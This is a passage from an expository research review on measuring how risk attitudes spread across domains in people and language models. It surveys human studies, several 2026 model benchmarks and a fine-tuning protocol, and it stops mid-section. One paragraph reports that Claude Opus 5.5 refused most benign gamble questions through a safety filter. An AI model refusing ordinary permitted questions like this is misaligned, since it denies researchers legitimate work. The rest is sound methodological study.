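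The study needed the before-and-after comparison to detect the effect on men, which disappeared when the researchers used only the data from after the earthquake. One likely reason is that risk-averse people already tended to live in places with a lower forecast danger from earthquakes.

Other shocks have made people either more or less willing to take risks. Hanaoka and colleagues cite studies that found people more risk-averse after natural disasters in Indonesia and Thailand, but less risk-averse after Hurricane Katrina and after civil conflict in Burundi. Baumann (2016), a student paper, collected 58 studies of various shocks. About half found that people became less risk-seeking, a quarter found the opposite, and the rest found mixed effects or none. If researchers can't predict whether a shock will make people more or less cautious with money, they are unlikely to learn much from it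 about how far the change spreads to other kinds of risk.

### A drug that acts on the whole person

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Many take *dopamine agonists*, drugs that mimic its effects. Some patients begin to gamble compulsively after starting these drugs, and researchers have asked whether their other behaviour changes too.

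Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they selected patients at random during scheduled clinic visits, interviewed them about four disorders, and received support from a drug manufacturer. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the preliminary rates the researchers presented at a conference.

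| Current disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of these | 17% | 7% |

All four disorders were at least twice as common among patients taking the drugs. Patients weren't randomly assigned to take them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, supports a causal link. Patients taking agonists reported every such behaviour more often than those who had never taken them, and most more often than those who had stopped.

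The disorders also cluster in the same patients. According to a German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, 14% of Weintraub's patients had a disorder, and a third of those had symptoms of more than one. If the four disorders occurred independently, even at the higher rates in the table, only about 8% of affected patients would have more than one.

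Still, two thirds of the affected patients had only one disorder. A cause that acts throughout the brain can produce an obvious problem in a single part of life, though diagnoses make these problems look more isolated than they are. A patient who gambles compulsively and has also started to spend a little too much counts as having only a gambling disorder.

These figures should not be treated as evidence about risk attitude. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019) describes the symptom these disorders share as a failure to resist an impulse that is ultimately harmful. A patient with a gambling disorder may place a bet despite thinking it is a terrible idea, whereas someone with a high tolerance for risk may decide that the same bet is worthwhile. Buying and eating don't require much uncertainty either, because a person who buys a tenth pair of shoes knows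 what they cost. The drugs may weaken control over several kinds of rewarding behaviour, in which case patients could gamble more with no change in the sum they would accept in place of a coin flip.

A language model could show a similar pattern. Training on lotteries might make it more likely to choose the option with the largest reward, which could change its answers in several domains even if its general attitude to uncertainty stayed the same.

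### Trying to change one attitude on purpose

The most direct test would be to change people's attitude to one kind of risk and then measure the others. One possibility is a priming experiment, which gives people a cue, or prime, meant to influence what they do next. *The Effects of Age, Priming, and Working Memory on Decision-Making* used a prime along with DOSPERT and a dice-gambling task. The researchers expected the prime to affect older adults more, but it did not. Among younger adults, only the more extraverted seemed more susceptible, and that effect was marginal. Scores in all five DOSPERT domains were also unrelated to risk-taking in the dice task. This null result about age doesn't show how far a successful change in one domain would spread.

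None of this research isolates how much changing one human risk attitude changes the others. The closest figure comes from the German panel, where attitudes to health risk changed by 0.55 points for each point of change in attitudes to financial risk. This probably overestimates the effect of changing only a person's attitude to financial risk, because it includes the effects of illness and anything else that alters both attitudes at once, as well as any change in how people use the scale. The figure makes some spread between domains unsurprising in people, but we can't use it to judge whether a model in which half of the change carries over is more or less humanlike than one in which a tenth does.

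To measure cleanly how much a change in one risk attitude carries over to others, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to training that directly affects only their financial risk attitude, then measure risk-taking and perceived risk in the other domains. The experiment would have to be large. If the training made people half a standard deviation more willing to take financial risks, and 30% of that carried over to health, health risk-taking would rise by 0.15 standard deviations. A simple comparison of trained and untrained people would need about 700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

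## How released models behave across domains, compared with people

To judge how far a trained risk attitude spreads, we first need to know how released models behave without that training. A model that already takes similar risks with money, health and its own computing power is a different starting point from one that is bold about some of these and cautious about others.

In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models a version of DOSPERT with ten items per domain. On a scale from 20 to 100, the models averaged about 70 for recreational risks, 66 for social, 55 for financial, 33 for health and 22 for ethical. People also score lowest on ethical risks, but not as close to the minimum. Five of the 12 models gave the lowest possible answer to every ethical item, so these items did little to distinguish bolder models from more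 cautious ones. All 12 models are now out of date, but three studies from 2026 cover much newer ones.

### Which tests predict a model's advice

Fish and colleagues wanted to know which measures of a model's risk-taking predict the advice it gives. They started with 54 models that six developers had released between January 2025 and July 2026. For the main analysis, they kept the 29 that got at least 95% of a set of questions about risky choice right and gave consistent answers to repeated questions. They also recruited 840 people in the United States and Britain, and kept the 547 who met their standards for attention, comprehension and not using AI.

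Each model took eight tests of three types:

- Two questionnaires: DOSPERT and a set of 53 other questions about risk.
- Two sets of lotteries, one with prizes of $10 and the other with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.
- Four tests based on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for retraining and start a new career. In two of them the model wrote advice, and another model judged whose advice was riskier. In the other two it chose between a bold reply by xAI's Grok 4.20 and a cautious one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

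The human participants answered DOSPERT, chose between small lotteries for real money, and did one of the two dilemma tasks. On DOSPERT they averaged 3.03 per item on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The models averaged 2.67, half a human standard deviation lower, and differed from one another less than half as much as people did. The models would look far more cautious beside Blais and Weber's respondents, who averaged about 3.7 per item.

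Models with higher DOSPERT scores gave riskier advice and preferred riskier replies, while lottery scores predicted neither. Among people, DOSPERT predicted which replies they preferred but not how risky their written advice to others was, and lotteries again predicted neither. The published scores imply these correlations:

| DOSPERT score compared with | 29 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the bold reply | 0.53 | 0.13 |
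| Riskiness of written advice | 0.39 | No clear relationship |
| Boldness with large lotteries | 0.03 | Not tested |

Fish and colleagues conclude that tests that work on people predict even more about models. The correlations exaggerate this difference, because each model's preference score came from 508 pairs of replies and each person's came from two, which makes people's scores noisier. Regression slopes are a fairer comparison, since noise in the outcome makes a slope less precise but doesn't shrink it. When the average DOSPERT rating was one point higher, the preference for the bold reply was 0.53 points stronger among models and 0.17 points stronger among people, on a scale from −2 to 2. The difference between these slopes is only borderline significant, even if we treat the 29 models as independent.

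Differences in the models' DOSPERT scores correspond to only small differences in their advice. On average, a model that scored one point higher per item was five percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. The boldest and most cautious of the 29 models were only 1.3 points apart, so their scores predict a difference of less than seven percentage points. The risk attitude of the person who wrote the dilemma had no detectable effect on the advice. If a good adviser should follow that person's attitude to risk, these models did not, although they had only a few sentences from which to infer it.

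The results also call for caution because the judging model agreed exactly with people about which of two replies was riskier 66% of the time, compared with 39% for random guessing. Two other judging models ranked the 29 models in almost the same order, so the measure is consistent, but it may not quite match what people mean by risky advice.

Among the eight tests, those of the same type correlated most strongly with one another. Questionnaires correlated moderately with dilemmas, and lotteries correlated with neither. The pattern was similar when the researchers used only DOSPERT's financial items, so lotteries don't differ from questionnaires simply because lotteries involve only money. The human results are similar, in that lottery choices contribute little to the general factor in risk-taking.

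### Bold about rafting, cautious about $10 million

Anthropic's Claude models show the gap most clearly. Most of them scored high on DOSPERT and gave fairly bold advice about dilemmas, but were among the most cautious with large lotteries.

| Model | DOSPERT, average per item | Certainty equivalent for large lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 13% below expected value |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 43% below |
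| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.37 | 6% below |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 42% below |
| Average of 29 models | 2.67 | 32% below |

Grok 4.20 rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at high water as 6 out of 7, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 5 and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok also chose a 1% chance of $10 million over a certain $30,000, while the other two chose the $30,000. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's DOSPERT score reflects openness to new experiences, while its lottery score reflects aversion to financial risk.

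The wording of the tests may also contribute. The DOSPERT prompt was about the model's own preferences, whereas the lottery prompt came from a user who wanted advice about an offer. Some models, including Opus 5, are more cautious on a person's behalf than on their own. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the dilemmas also came from people seeking advice, and Claude models were relatively bold about those.

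Opus 5's answers are coherent. Someone with $50,000 in the bank and a CRRA utility curve with θ = 1 would prefer any sure sum above about $2,700 to the 1% chance of $10 million, and the same person might also love rafting.

### Scenarios compared with bare numbers

A model may be more cautious in one scenario than in another only because the numbers differ. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* accounts for this by first testing each model on gambles with no story attached. The researchers gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying a higher or a lower amount. They varied the gamble's spread and its expected value, which ranged from $4 to $200. They then used the results to predict how each model would treat any similar gamble.

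They then ran 21 conditions that included some context. Eight used tokens in a game and varied who received them and what they could be used for. The other 13 were short scenarios, six about human affairs such as medicine, farming and pensions, and seven about an AI system's own situation, such as its computing power or its freedom to act without human review.

The scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the gamble's worse outcome, 1 is its better outcome and 0.5 is risk-neutral. In one scenario, a pension fund can take a sure annual return or an even chance of 12% or 2%. A model that is indifferent between a sure 5% and the gamble scores (5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.30. If it scores 0.48 on a bare gamble with the same structure, the effect of the scenario is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18, a shift towards caution.

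| Model | Score on bare gambles | Effect of adding context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45 to 0.48 | More cautious about the pension fund, otherwise no clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 to 0.48 | No clear change |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 to 0.46 | More cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 to 0.43 | Closer to risk-neutral almost everywhere |

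Of the three remaining models, Kimi K3 reacted differently across scenarios, as Opus 5 did. GLM-5.2 was very cautious with bare gambles, especially large ones, and Qwen3-8B's answers were too erratic to give a baseline. No model avoided risk in some conditions and sought it in others, so even Opus 5 varied only in how cautious it was.

The most extreme result was Opus 5's response to a scenario about its own autonomy. It could either make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review or take an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45. Its score was 0.44 below its baseline, the largest shift for any model with a baseline.

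This probably shouldn't count as risk aversion. The scoring assumes that more autonomy is better, but Opus 5 described human oversight as "a mechanism that catches my errors" and saw no value in deciding alone for its own sake. An agent that prefers less autonomy would take 14 over an average of 45 even if it were risk-neutral. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did treat autonomy as something to maximise, and both calculated the average of 45 and chose the gamble over a sure 34.

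The pension scenario is better evidence of caution. Several models justified a safe choice by citing the fund's fixed obligations to retired teachers, whom a shortfall would hurt more than a surplus would help. This is an argument for a concave utility curve, and a human trustee might well make it.

### Who benefits and how much is at stake

In one set of conditions, the models chose between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or none. The researchers told each model that the tokens were for itself, for a person or for another AI. A risk-neutral model would have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5 rather than 10, because the sure amounts rose in steps.

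| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Five of the nine models took different amounts of risk for different recipients, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. People are also slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. In the models, the difference is clear but modest. For Opus 5, it is about a twentieth of the gap between the gamble's best and worst outcomes.

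The researchers then gave the tokens a purpose. The tokens could buy extra processors for an AI, determine how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or be worth $10 each to a person. Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, reacted to at least one of these purposes, and 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards caution.

Larger sums also made the leading models more cautious. Each gamble paid either 50% more or 50% less than its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the gamble. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

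A single risk attitude can produce these changes. An agent with CRRA utility, θ = 1 and about $6 million in wealth would also be almost risk-neutral at $10 and give up 8% at $10 million. A test with small prizes can therefore make a model look risk-neutral when it isn't. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalents for large lotteries were on average 39% below expected value, though their lotteries also included very small chances of enormous prizes.

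### Unstable answers and refusals

A difference between scenarios means little if a model's answers also change with trivial details of the prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* tested four models on a single token gamble, repeating the question and varying its wording, order and format. The text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but the figures show it varied most. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeats of the same prompt, compared with 0.03 or less for the others. It also changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately, while the other models' certainty equivalents stayed the same.

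This instability is too small to explain Opus 5's responses to the scenarios. A change of 1.5 tokens on a gamble for 20 tokens is 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the autonomy scenario moved the model by 0.44. Smaller shifts are harder to separate from the effects of wording.

The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5, the next version, but left it out of the analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused 70% of the questions in the AI scenarios and 33% in the human ones, and it refused every time the tokens were for the model itself. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 questions.

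The paper describes Opus 5.5 as extremely risk-averse, but its refusals seem to depend more on wording than on risk aversion. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first. The refusals came from a safety filter and included no reasons. Anyone who counts refusals as choices of the safe option will mistake a change in the filter for a change in risk attitude.

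### Six models on three tasks

None of these tests separates a model's risk attitude from the risk it perceives. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* attempts this by asking for both a risk rating and a decision. Six models and 100 people did three tasks:

- Steering a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, then rating how dangerous the trip was.
- Rating how much danger a patient was in and assigning a level of urgency.
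- Rating the risk in a market and dividing money among three assets, some more volatile than others.

For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve that relates perceived risk to the boldness of the decision. The average height of the curve is their measure of risk attitude. If two models both rate a patient's danger at 60 out of 100 and one assigns a less urgent level, it has the bolder attitude. The models came out in these orders:

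| Task | From most cautious to boldest |
|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 |
| Patient | Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max, GPT-5.2 |
| Investment | Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max, GPT-5.2 |

The six models ranked in exactly the same order of risk-taking in the patient and investment tasks. Their order in the drone task had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.33 with that order. The difference is entirely due to Grok 4, which took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among all three orders, is 0.62 with Grok 4, just short of significance, and 1.00 without it, which is significant.

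Removing the one model that doesn't fit is a questionable way to show consistency, but the agreement among the other five is unlikely to be luck. If the orders were random, the chance that all three tasks would put at least one group of five models in the same order would be less than 1 in 2,000. Six models are therefore enough to show that some models keep their order across very different tasks, but too few to estimate how common exceptions are, since one exception in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 60%.

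Six models are also too few to show whether models are more consistent than people. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.33 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.5, which is at the top of the range for people across domains. But with six models, a tau has to reach about 0.87 to be statistically significant. The paper doesn't report rank agreement across tasks for the 100 people, so there is no direct comparison. It does report that the models' attitudes fell within a narrow part of the human range.

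Grok 4's reversal may not reflect its attitude to risk. The drone score compares how often the pilot corrected its course with how often it pressed forward while the wind was blowing, so a model that failed to work out the wind would make few corrections and look bold. Grok 4 was also one of the less consistent models when the researchers repeated the same conditions.

### When uniformity comes from arithmetic

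If a model calculates the expected value of every gamble and chooses the option with the higher value, it will have the same risk score for money, crops and computing power, unlike nearly every person. This consistency could come from a habit of solving word problems, though it may look like a single strong risk attitude.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* supports the second reading. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined the reasoning in their answers. Most of the older models could already calculate expected values, but they often chose based on the details of the scenario instead. Newer models were more likely to follow the calculation. Among GPT's answers that chose the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario completely rose from 35% for the older model to 93% for the newer one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect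 what produced an answer, but here it fits the choices. Context shifted the older models' scores in 65 of 131 usable conditions and the newer models' in 43 of 141.

Following expected value is coherent, because it amounts to having a straight utility curve for whatever unit the question uses, but the answer depends on the unit. In the pension scenario, the gamble's average annual return is 7%. But over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, an average of $2.16, which is what a steady 8% return would produce. A model that is risk-neutral about annual return would therefore take a sure 7.5% over the gamble, while one that is risk-neutral about final wealth would refuse it.

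Ignoring the story is also reasonable in some scenarios. In the medical one, a policymaker chooses between a drug that gives patients 8.5 more years on average and one that gives half of them 15 years and the other half two. With thousands of patients, both averages are nearly certain, so the policymaker has little risk to avoid.

A habit of calculating should matter less when a question contains no numbers, and this seems to be the case. On bare gambles and in most numerical scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly risk-neutral and Opus 5 was more cautious. The order reversed when Fish and colleagues ranked 29 models by the advice they wrote about people's dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most cautious advice of all, and Opus 5 was bolder than average.

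Models' tendency to calculate expected value also makes it hard to study whether their rank order holds across domains. In the lotteries with $10 prizes, 14 of the 29 models had the same score, the one produced by always choosing the higher expected value. With about half the models tied, this score is little help in predicting which are bolder elsewhere. Low correlations between small lotteries and other measures may therefore have a different cause in models than in people, whose lottery choices vary widely but are noisy.

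### Whether models form a population

The human correlations come from hundreds or thousands of people who mostly grew up in different households. The 29 models come from six developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 23 of them, and one of those three made ten. Successive versions from one developer probably share much of their training data and methods, so the models are less independent of each other than the people are.

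The published DOSPERT scores suggest that a model's score depends heavily on its developer. About 80% of the variation is between developers, compared with about 18% expected if developers made no difference. xAI's and Anthropic's models score high, and Google's score low. The number of independent cases is therefore much closer to six, the number of developers, than to 29, the number of models, so the usual significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

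Across all 29 models, DOSPERT scores correlate at 0.53 with a preference for bold replies, but within developers the correlation falls to about 0.09. The questionnaire therefore helps predict that Anthropic's models prefer bolder replies than OpenAI's, but barely helps predict which of Anthropic's models prefers them most. For written advice, the correlation falls only from 0.39 to 0.34. With so few models, neither within-developer correlation is clearly different from zero.

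Fish and colleagues also checked their results on seven newer models. Five passed the quality checks, and the results for all five were roughly what their DOSPERT scores predicted. This suggests that the scores could be an easy way to forecast how the next release will behave. But the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the check may mostly show that these companies' models behave similarly from one version to the next.

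Selection makes the comparison with people even harder. The quality checks removed 25 of the 54 models, many of them for inconsistent answers, and removing inconsistent respondents tends to raise correlations. The researchers screened people too, but mainly for inattention and misunderstanding. Developers also select to some extent before release, since a company is unlikely to ship a model that recommends drunk driving. This may be one reason models differ much less than people do.

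The leading models are most of what people can use, so for some purposes they need not be treated as a sample from a larger group. A hospital choosing between them can rely on the differences it measures, whatever caused them. But a correlation across models is much weaker evidence of how risk attitudes are connected within any one model. If one company trains its models to be adventurous in conversation and relaxed about users' choices, those two traits will go together across companies even if changing one would not change the other.

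## How to measure transfer and score it against people

The basic test for transfer is to train a model on choices about money and then check whether its answers about health have changed. Those answers can also change for reasons unrelated to risk, so most of the procedure is designed to rule out those reasons.

### Train in both directions

The experimenter trains one copy of a model to be bolder with money and another to be more cautious. The experimenter can also aim for a particular level of boldness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that an open model's choices closely matched several preset levels of risk tolerance after fine-tuning.

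Comparing the bold and cautious copies helps separate the effect of risk training from the side effects of any training. Suppose the bold copy's health score rises by 1.0 human standard deviation (SD) and the cautious copy's falls by 0.4. An experimenter with only the bold copy would report an effect of 1.0 SD. With both copies, the experimenter can see that half the difference between the changes, 0.7 SD, depends on the direction of training. Half their sum, 0.3 SD, is a shift that both copies share, perhaps because fine-tuning made them give higher ratings in general.

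This calculation assumes that the two kinds of training are equally strong and that scores have room to move both ways, but scores often lack that room. Zeng and colleagues' models, for example, already scored close to the minimum on ethical risks, so cautious training could hardly have lowered those scores.

The training questions also need some balance, because if the gamble is always the right answer, the model may just learn to pick gambles. Some questions can have a safe option that even a risk-seeking agent should choose. For example, an agent with the most risk-seeking of Wang and colleagues' curves should prefer a sure $95 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Dhoot and colleagues guarded against the opposite problem when they described a cautious agent to their models, using worked examples that favoured the safe option in half of the cases and the gamble in the other half. The riskier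 option should also come first in half of the questions, or the model may learn to choose an option by its position.

The experimenter should train each copy several times with different *random seeds*, the numbers that set the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data can produce matching choices about lotteries but different choices in domains that the training did not cover. Varying the seed doesn't show whether a result holds beyond the model tested, so it's worth repeating the experiment on at least one other model. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) repeats its experiment on two other sizes of its main model and on models from two other developers.

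### Add control models

One control is a copy of the model trained on the same lotteries with randomly chosen answers. Its training data has the same format and sums of money, so if its health answers change as much as the bold copy's, the change probably has nothing to do with risk. But random answers teach the model to choose each option about half the time, so a model that used to choose the riskier lottery 30% of the time will become bolder.

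A second control avoids this by using questions about money and percentages that people would answer the same way whatever their risk attitude. For example, anyone who wants more money would prefer an even chance of $100 to an even chance of $80. Training on such questions teaches the topic and format without rewarding boldness or caution.

Controls can change how we interpret a result. Dhoot and colleagues trained models to follow written descriptions of a risk-averse character, and trained others on three control descriptions. Two of their four models became less decisive in their preferences after the risk-averse training. Training on the control descriptions reduced decisiveness by at least as much, so the training process probably caused the drop, not risk aversion.

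Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that standard tests miss. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined models trained to have unusual traits. Most had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from, although most still did well on a standard knowledge test. In one group of models, 15% of answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training data, sometimes in reply to unrelated prompts. A commenter thought the loss of coherence might be real but considered the other evidence weak, partly because a model trained to be poetic, for example, is bound to follow precise instructions less well.

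This kind of damage can look like a greater willingness to take risks. Suppose a model gives DOSPERT's six ethical items an average rating of 1.2 out of 7, and training causes it to answer 10% of items at random. Random ratings average 4, so the model's average rating rises by 0.1 × (4 − 1.2) = 0.28. Over six items, that adds 1.7 points to the domain score, or a quarter of a human SD. Scores would also rise in every other domain where the model's average rating used to be below 4. Asking each question several times helps to detect this, because a damaged model's answers will vary more than before.

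### Test every domain in more than one way

Each domain needs three kinds of test: questionnaire items, choices with stated odds, and open requests for advice. For health, these could be DOSPERT's items about seat belts and alcohol, a choice between five more healthy years and an even chance of twelve or none, and a letter from a patient with a bad knee. The odds and relative payoffs should be the same in every domain, since *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* shows that a model's choices depend on the numbers as well as the scenario. Each test should run in a new conversation, because a model that has just described itself as bold may choose boldly to be consistent. Fish and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times and swapped the order of the lottery options in half of the repeats.

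Some tests should also use a different format from the one used in training. Dhoot and colleagues hid the decision inside a larger piece of work, made the model act through a software tool, replaced percentages with words such as "likely", and asked the model to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu. Models that had been trained on menus to be cautious often answered the budget question in the format they had learned and put the whole budget on the gamble. An experimenter who used only the budget question might have concluded that the training had backfired, when the models had probably just failed to handle a new kind of question.

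The experimenter should also collect ratings of perceived risk and expected benefit for every activity. After lottery training, Wang and colleagues' most risk-seeking model had the highest DOSPERT scores for risk-taking and the lowest for perceived risk. They interpreted this as a higher tolerance for risk, but the lower perceived risk could by itself explain some of the increase in risk-taking.

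The risk–return model gives a rough way to separate a change in perception from a change in risk attitude. Suppose a language model's risk-taking rating for an activity rises by one point, its perceived risk falls by one point and its expected benefit stays the same. If the original model's ratings imply that each point of perceived risk lowers risk-taking by 0.6 points, the change in perception explains 0.6 points of the increase, which leaves 0.4 points for a change in risk attitude. The 0.6 estimate will be imprecise if it comes from only a few items.

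### Questionnaires and behaviour can change separately

The main reason for using several kinds of test comes from Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. For each of four open models, they altered the model's internal calculations in the same way while it filled in two questionnaires, including DOSPERT, and while it played text versions of the card and balloon tasks that psychologists give to people.

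The researchers built these interventions from three kinds of material and tried each in many combinations of model and test. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random interventions.

| What the intervention came from | Clear effect on questionnaires | Clear effect on games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 31 of 40 combinations | 0 of 40 |
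| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

The instructions seem to be an exception, but only 32% of their effect on the games remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. Interventions built from a model's choices in one game kept just 7% of their effect in the other. So a model can make bolder choices in one game without making bolder choices in another, even when both are simple games about points or money.

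Kocielnik and colleagues also combined interventions to make a model describe itself as cautious while playing boldly, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

These models were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, and fine-tuning may connect self-description and behaviour more closely than a temporary intervention does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. DOSPERT scores also modestly predict the riskiness of released models' advice, but that correlation across models may not hold when someone retrains one of them. If an experiment has only questionnaire results, the safest conclusion is that training changed how the model describes itself.

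### Check for a change in answering style

On all 30 DOSPERT items, a higher rating means more risk-taking, so DOSPERT alone can't distinguish a bolder model from one that now rates everything higher. Psychologists solve this with *reversed items*, on which a bold person gives a low rating. "Wearing a seat belt on every journey" would be one.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how to use them. They divide a respondent's answers into a trait and a *response bias*, which is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says:

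trait = midpoint + (ordinary average − reversed average) / 2

response bias = (ordinary average + reversed average) / 2 − midpoint

Here is an invented example on DOSPERT's scale from 1 to 7, which has a midpoint of 4.

| | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| After training | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The ordinary items suggest that the model became two points bolder, but one of those points is response bias.

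Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which nearly half the items were reversed. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. They also gave the models 24 measures of risk preference, including DOSPERT's scales. On measures with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally indicate a very consistent trait. On measures that balanced reversed and unreversed items, it fell to about zero. A model's consistent answers to DOSPERT are therefore poor evidence that it has a risk attitude.

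The problem is less severe for transfer, because subtracting a model's earlier answers removes any bias that training leaves unchanged. The newest proprietary models showed about half as much bias as the open ones, though still more than the average person. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests contain stable information about individual models, although the models' profiles vary with the language and the response format. Psychological tests of models therefore have some value, but an experimenter has to check whether training changed the bias.

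People usually have a bias towards agreement, but language models may not share it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models with questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards answering "no". Four of the five did so even when "no" meant agreeing with the statement. A standard correction for excessive agreement would have made their scores less accurate.

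Risk-free items provide another check. If a model's rating for "reading a novel at home" rises by half a point, something other than risk attitude has probably changed. These items are useful only if the original ratings are near the middle of the scale. If a model already rates seat belts and novels at 7, the top of the scale, the experimenter would miss an upward shift.

Labeling the risky option A in half of the choice questions and B in the other half does the same job as reversing items in a questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the rating scale on half of a questionnaire's items might also work, without writing new ones. They found that reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem, but nobody had tested reversing it on half.

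### Convert the changes to human standard deviations

Suppose that, after all these checks, the bold copy's DOSPERT scores have risen by 11.6 points for money and 7.4 points for health. Among Blais and Weber's adults, the standard deviations were 7.7 points for money and 7.4 for health, so the increases are 1.5 and 1.0 human standard deviations.

transfer ratio = change in the untrained domain / change in the trained domain = 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67

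Converting points to standard deviations (SDs) matters because people vary more in some domains than in others. A six-point change is 0.66 SDs for recreational risks but 1.05 SDs for social risks, where people differ less.

Both changes should come from the same kind of test. Measuring money with lotteries, which the model trained on, and health with a questionnaire would distort the transfer ratio, because noise inflates the human SD for lotteries and makes any change in a model look smaller. If a lottery task has a reliability of 0.25, a change of one true SD appears as √0.25 = 0.5 SDs. On a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7, the same change appears as 0.84 SDs. A model that had changed equally in both domains would then have a transfer ratio of about 1.7 instead of 1.

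The ratio is also meaningless if the score in the trained domain has hardly changed. If the scores for money and health both rise by 0.1 SDs, the ratio is 1, even though both changes could be noise. Researchers should report both changes, and include the ratio only if the change in the trained domain is clearly different from zero.

Different seeds show how precise the ratio is. Here are five invented training runs whose averages match the example.

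| Seed | Change in money (SDs) | Change in health (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 |

To get an interval, we subtract 0.67 times the money change from the health change in each run. The five remainders average zero and have a standard error of 0.104. Dividing by the average money change of 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.07 for the ratio. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from 0.47 to 0.86.

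Even this interval is too narrow, because it doesn't account for the choice of items. The health score is the sum of six ratings, so if a model's rating of riding a motorcycle without a helmet went from 1 to 7 and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 0.8 SDs. Researchers should check that any change in the score does not depend on one or two items.

### Compare the ratio with the human slope

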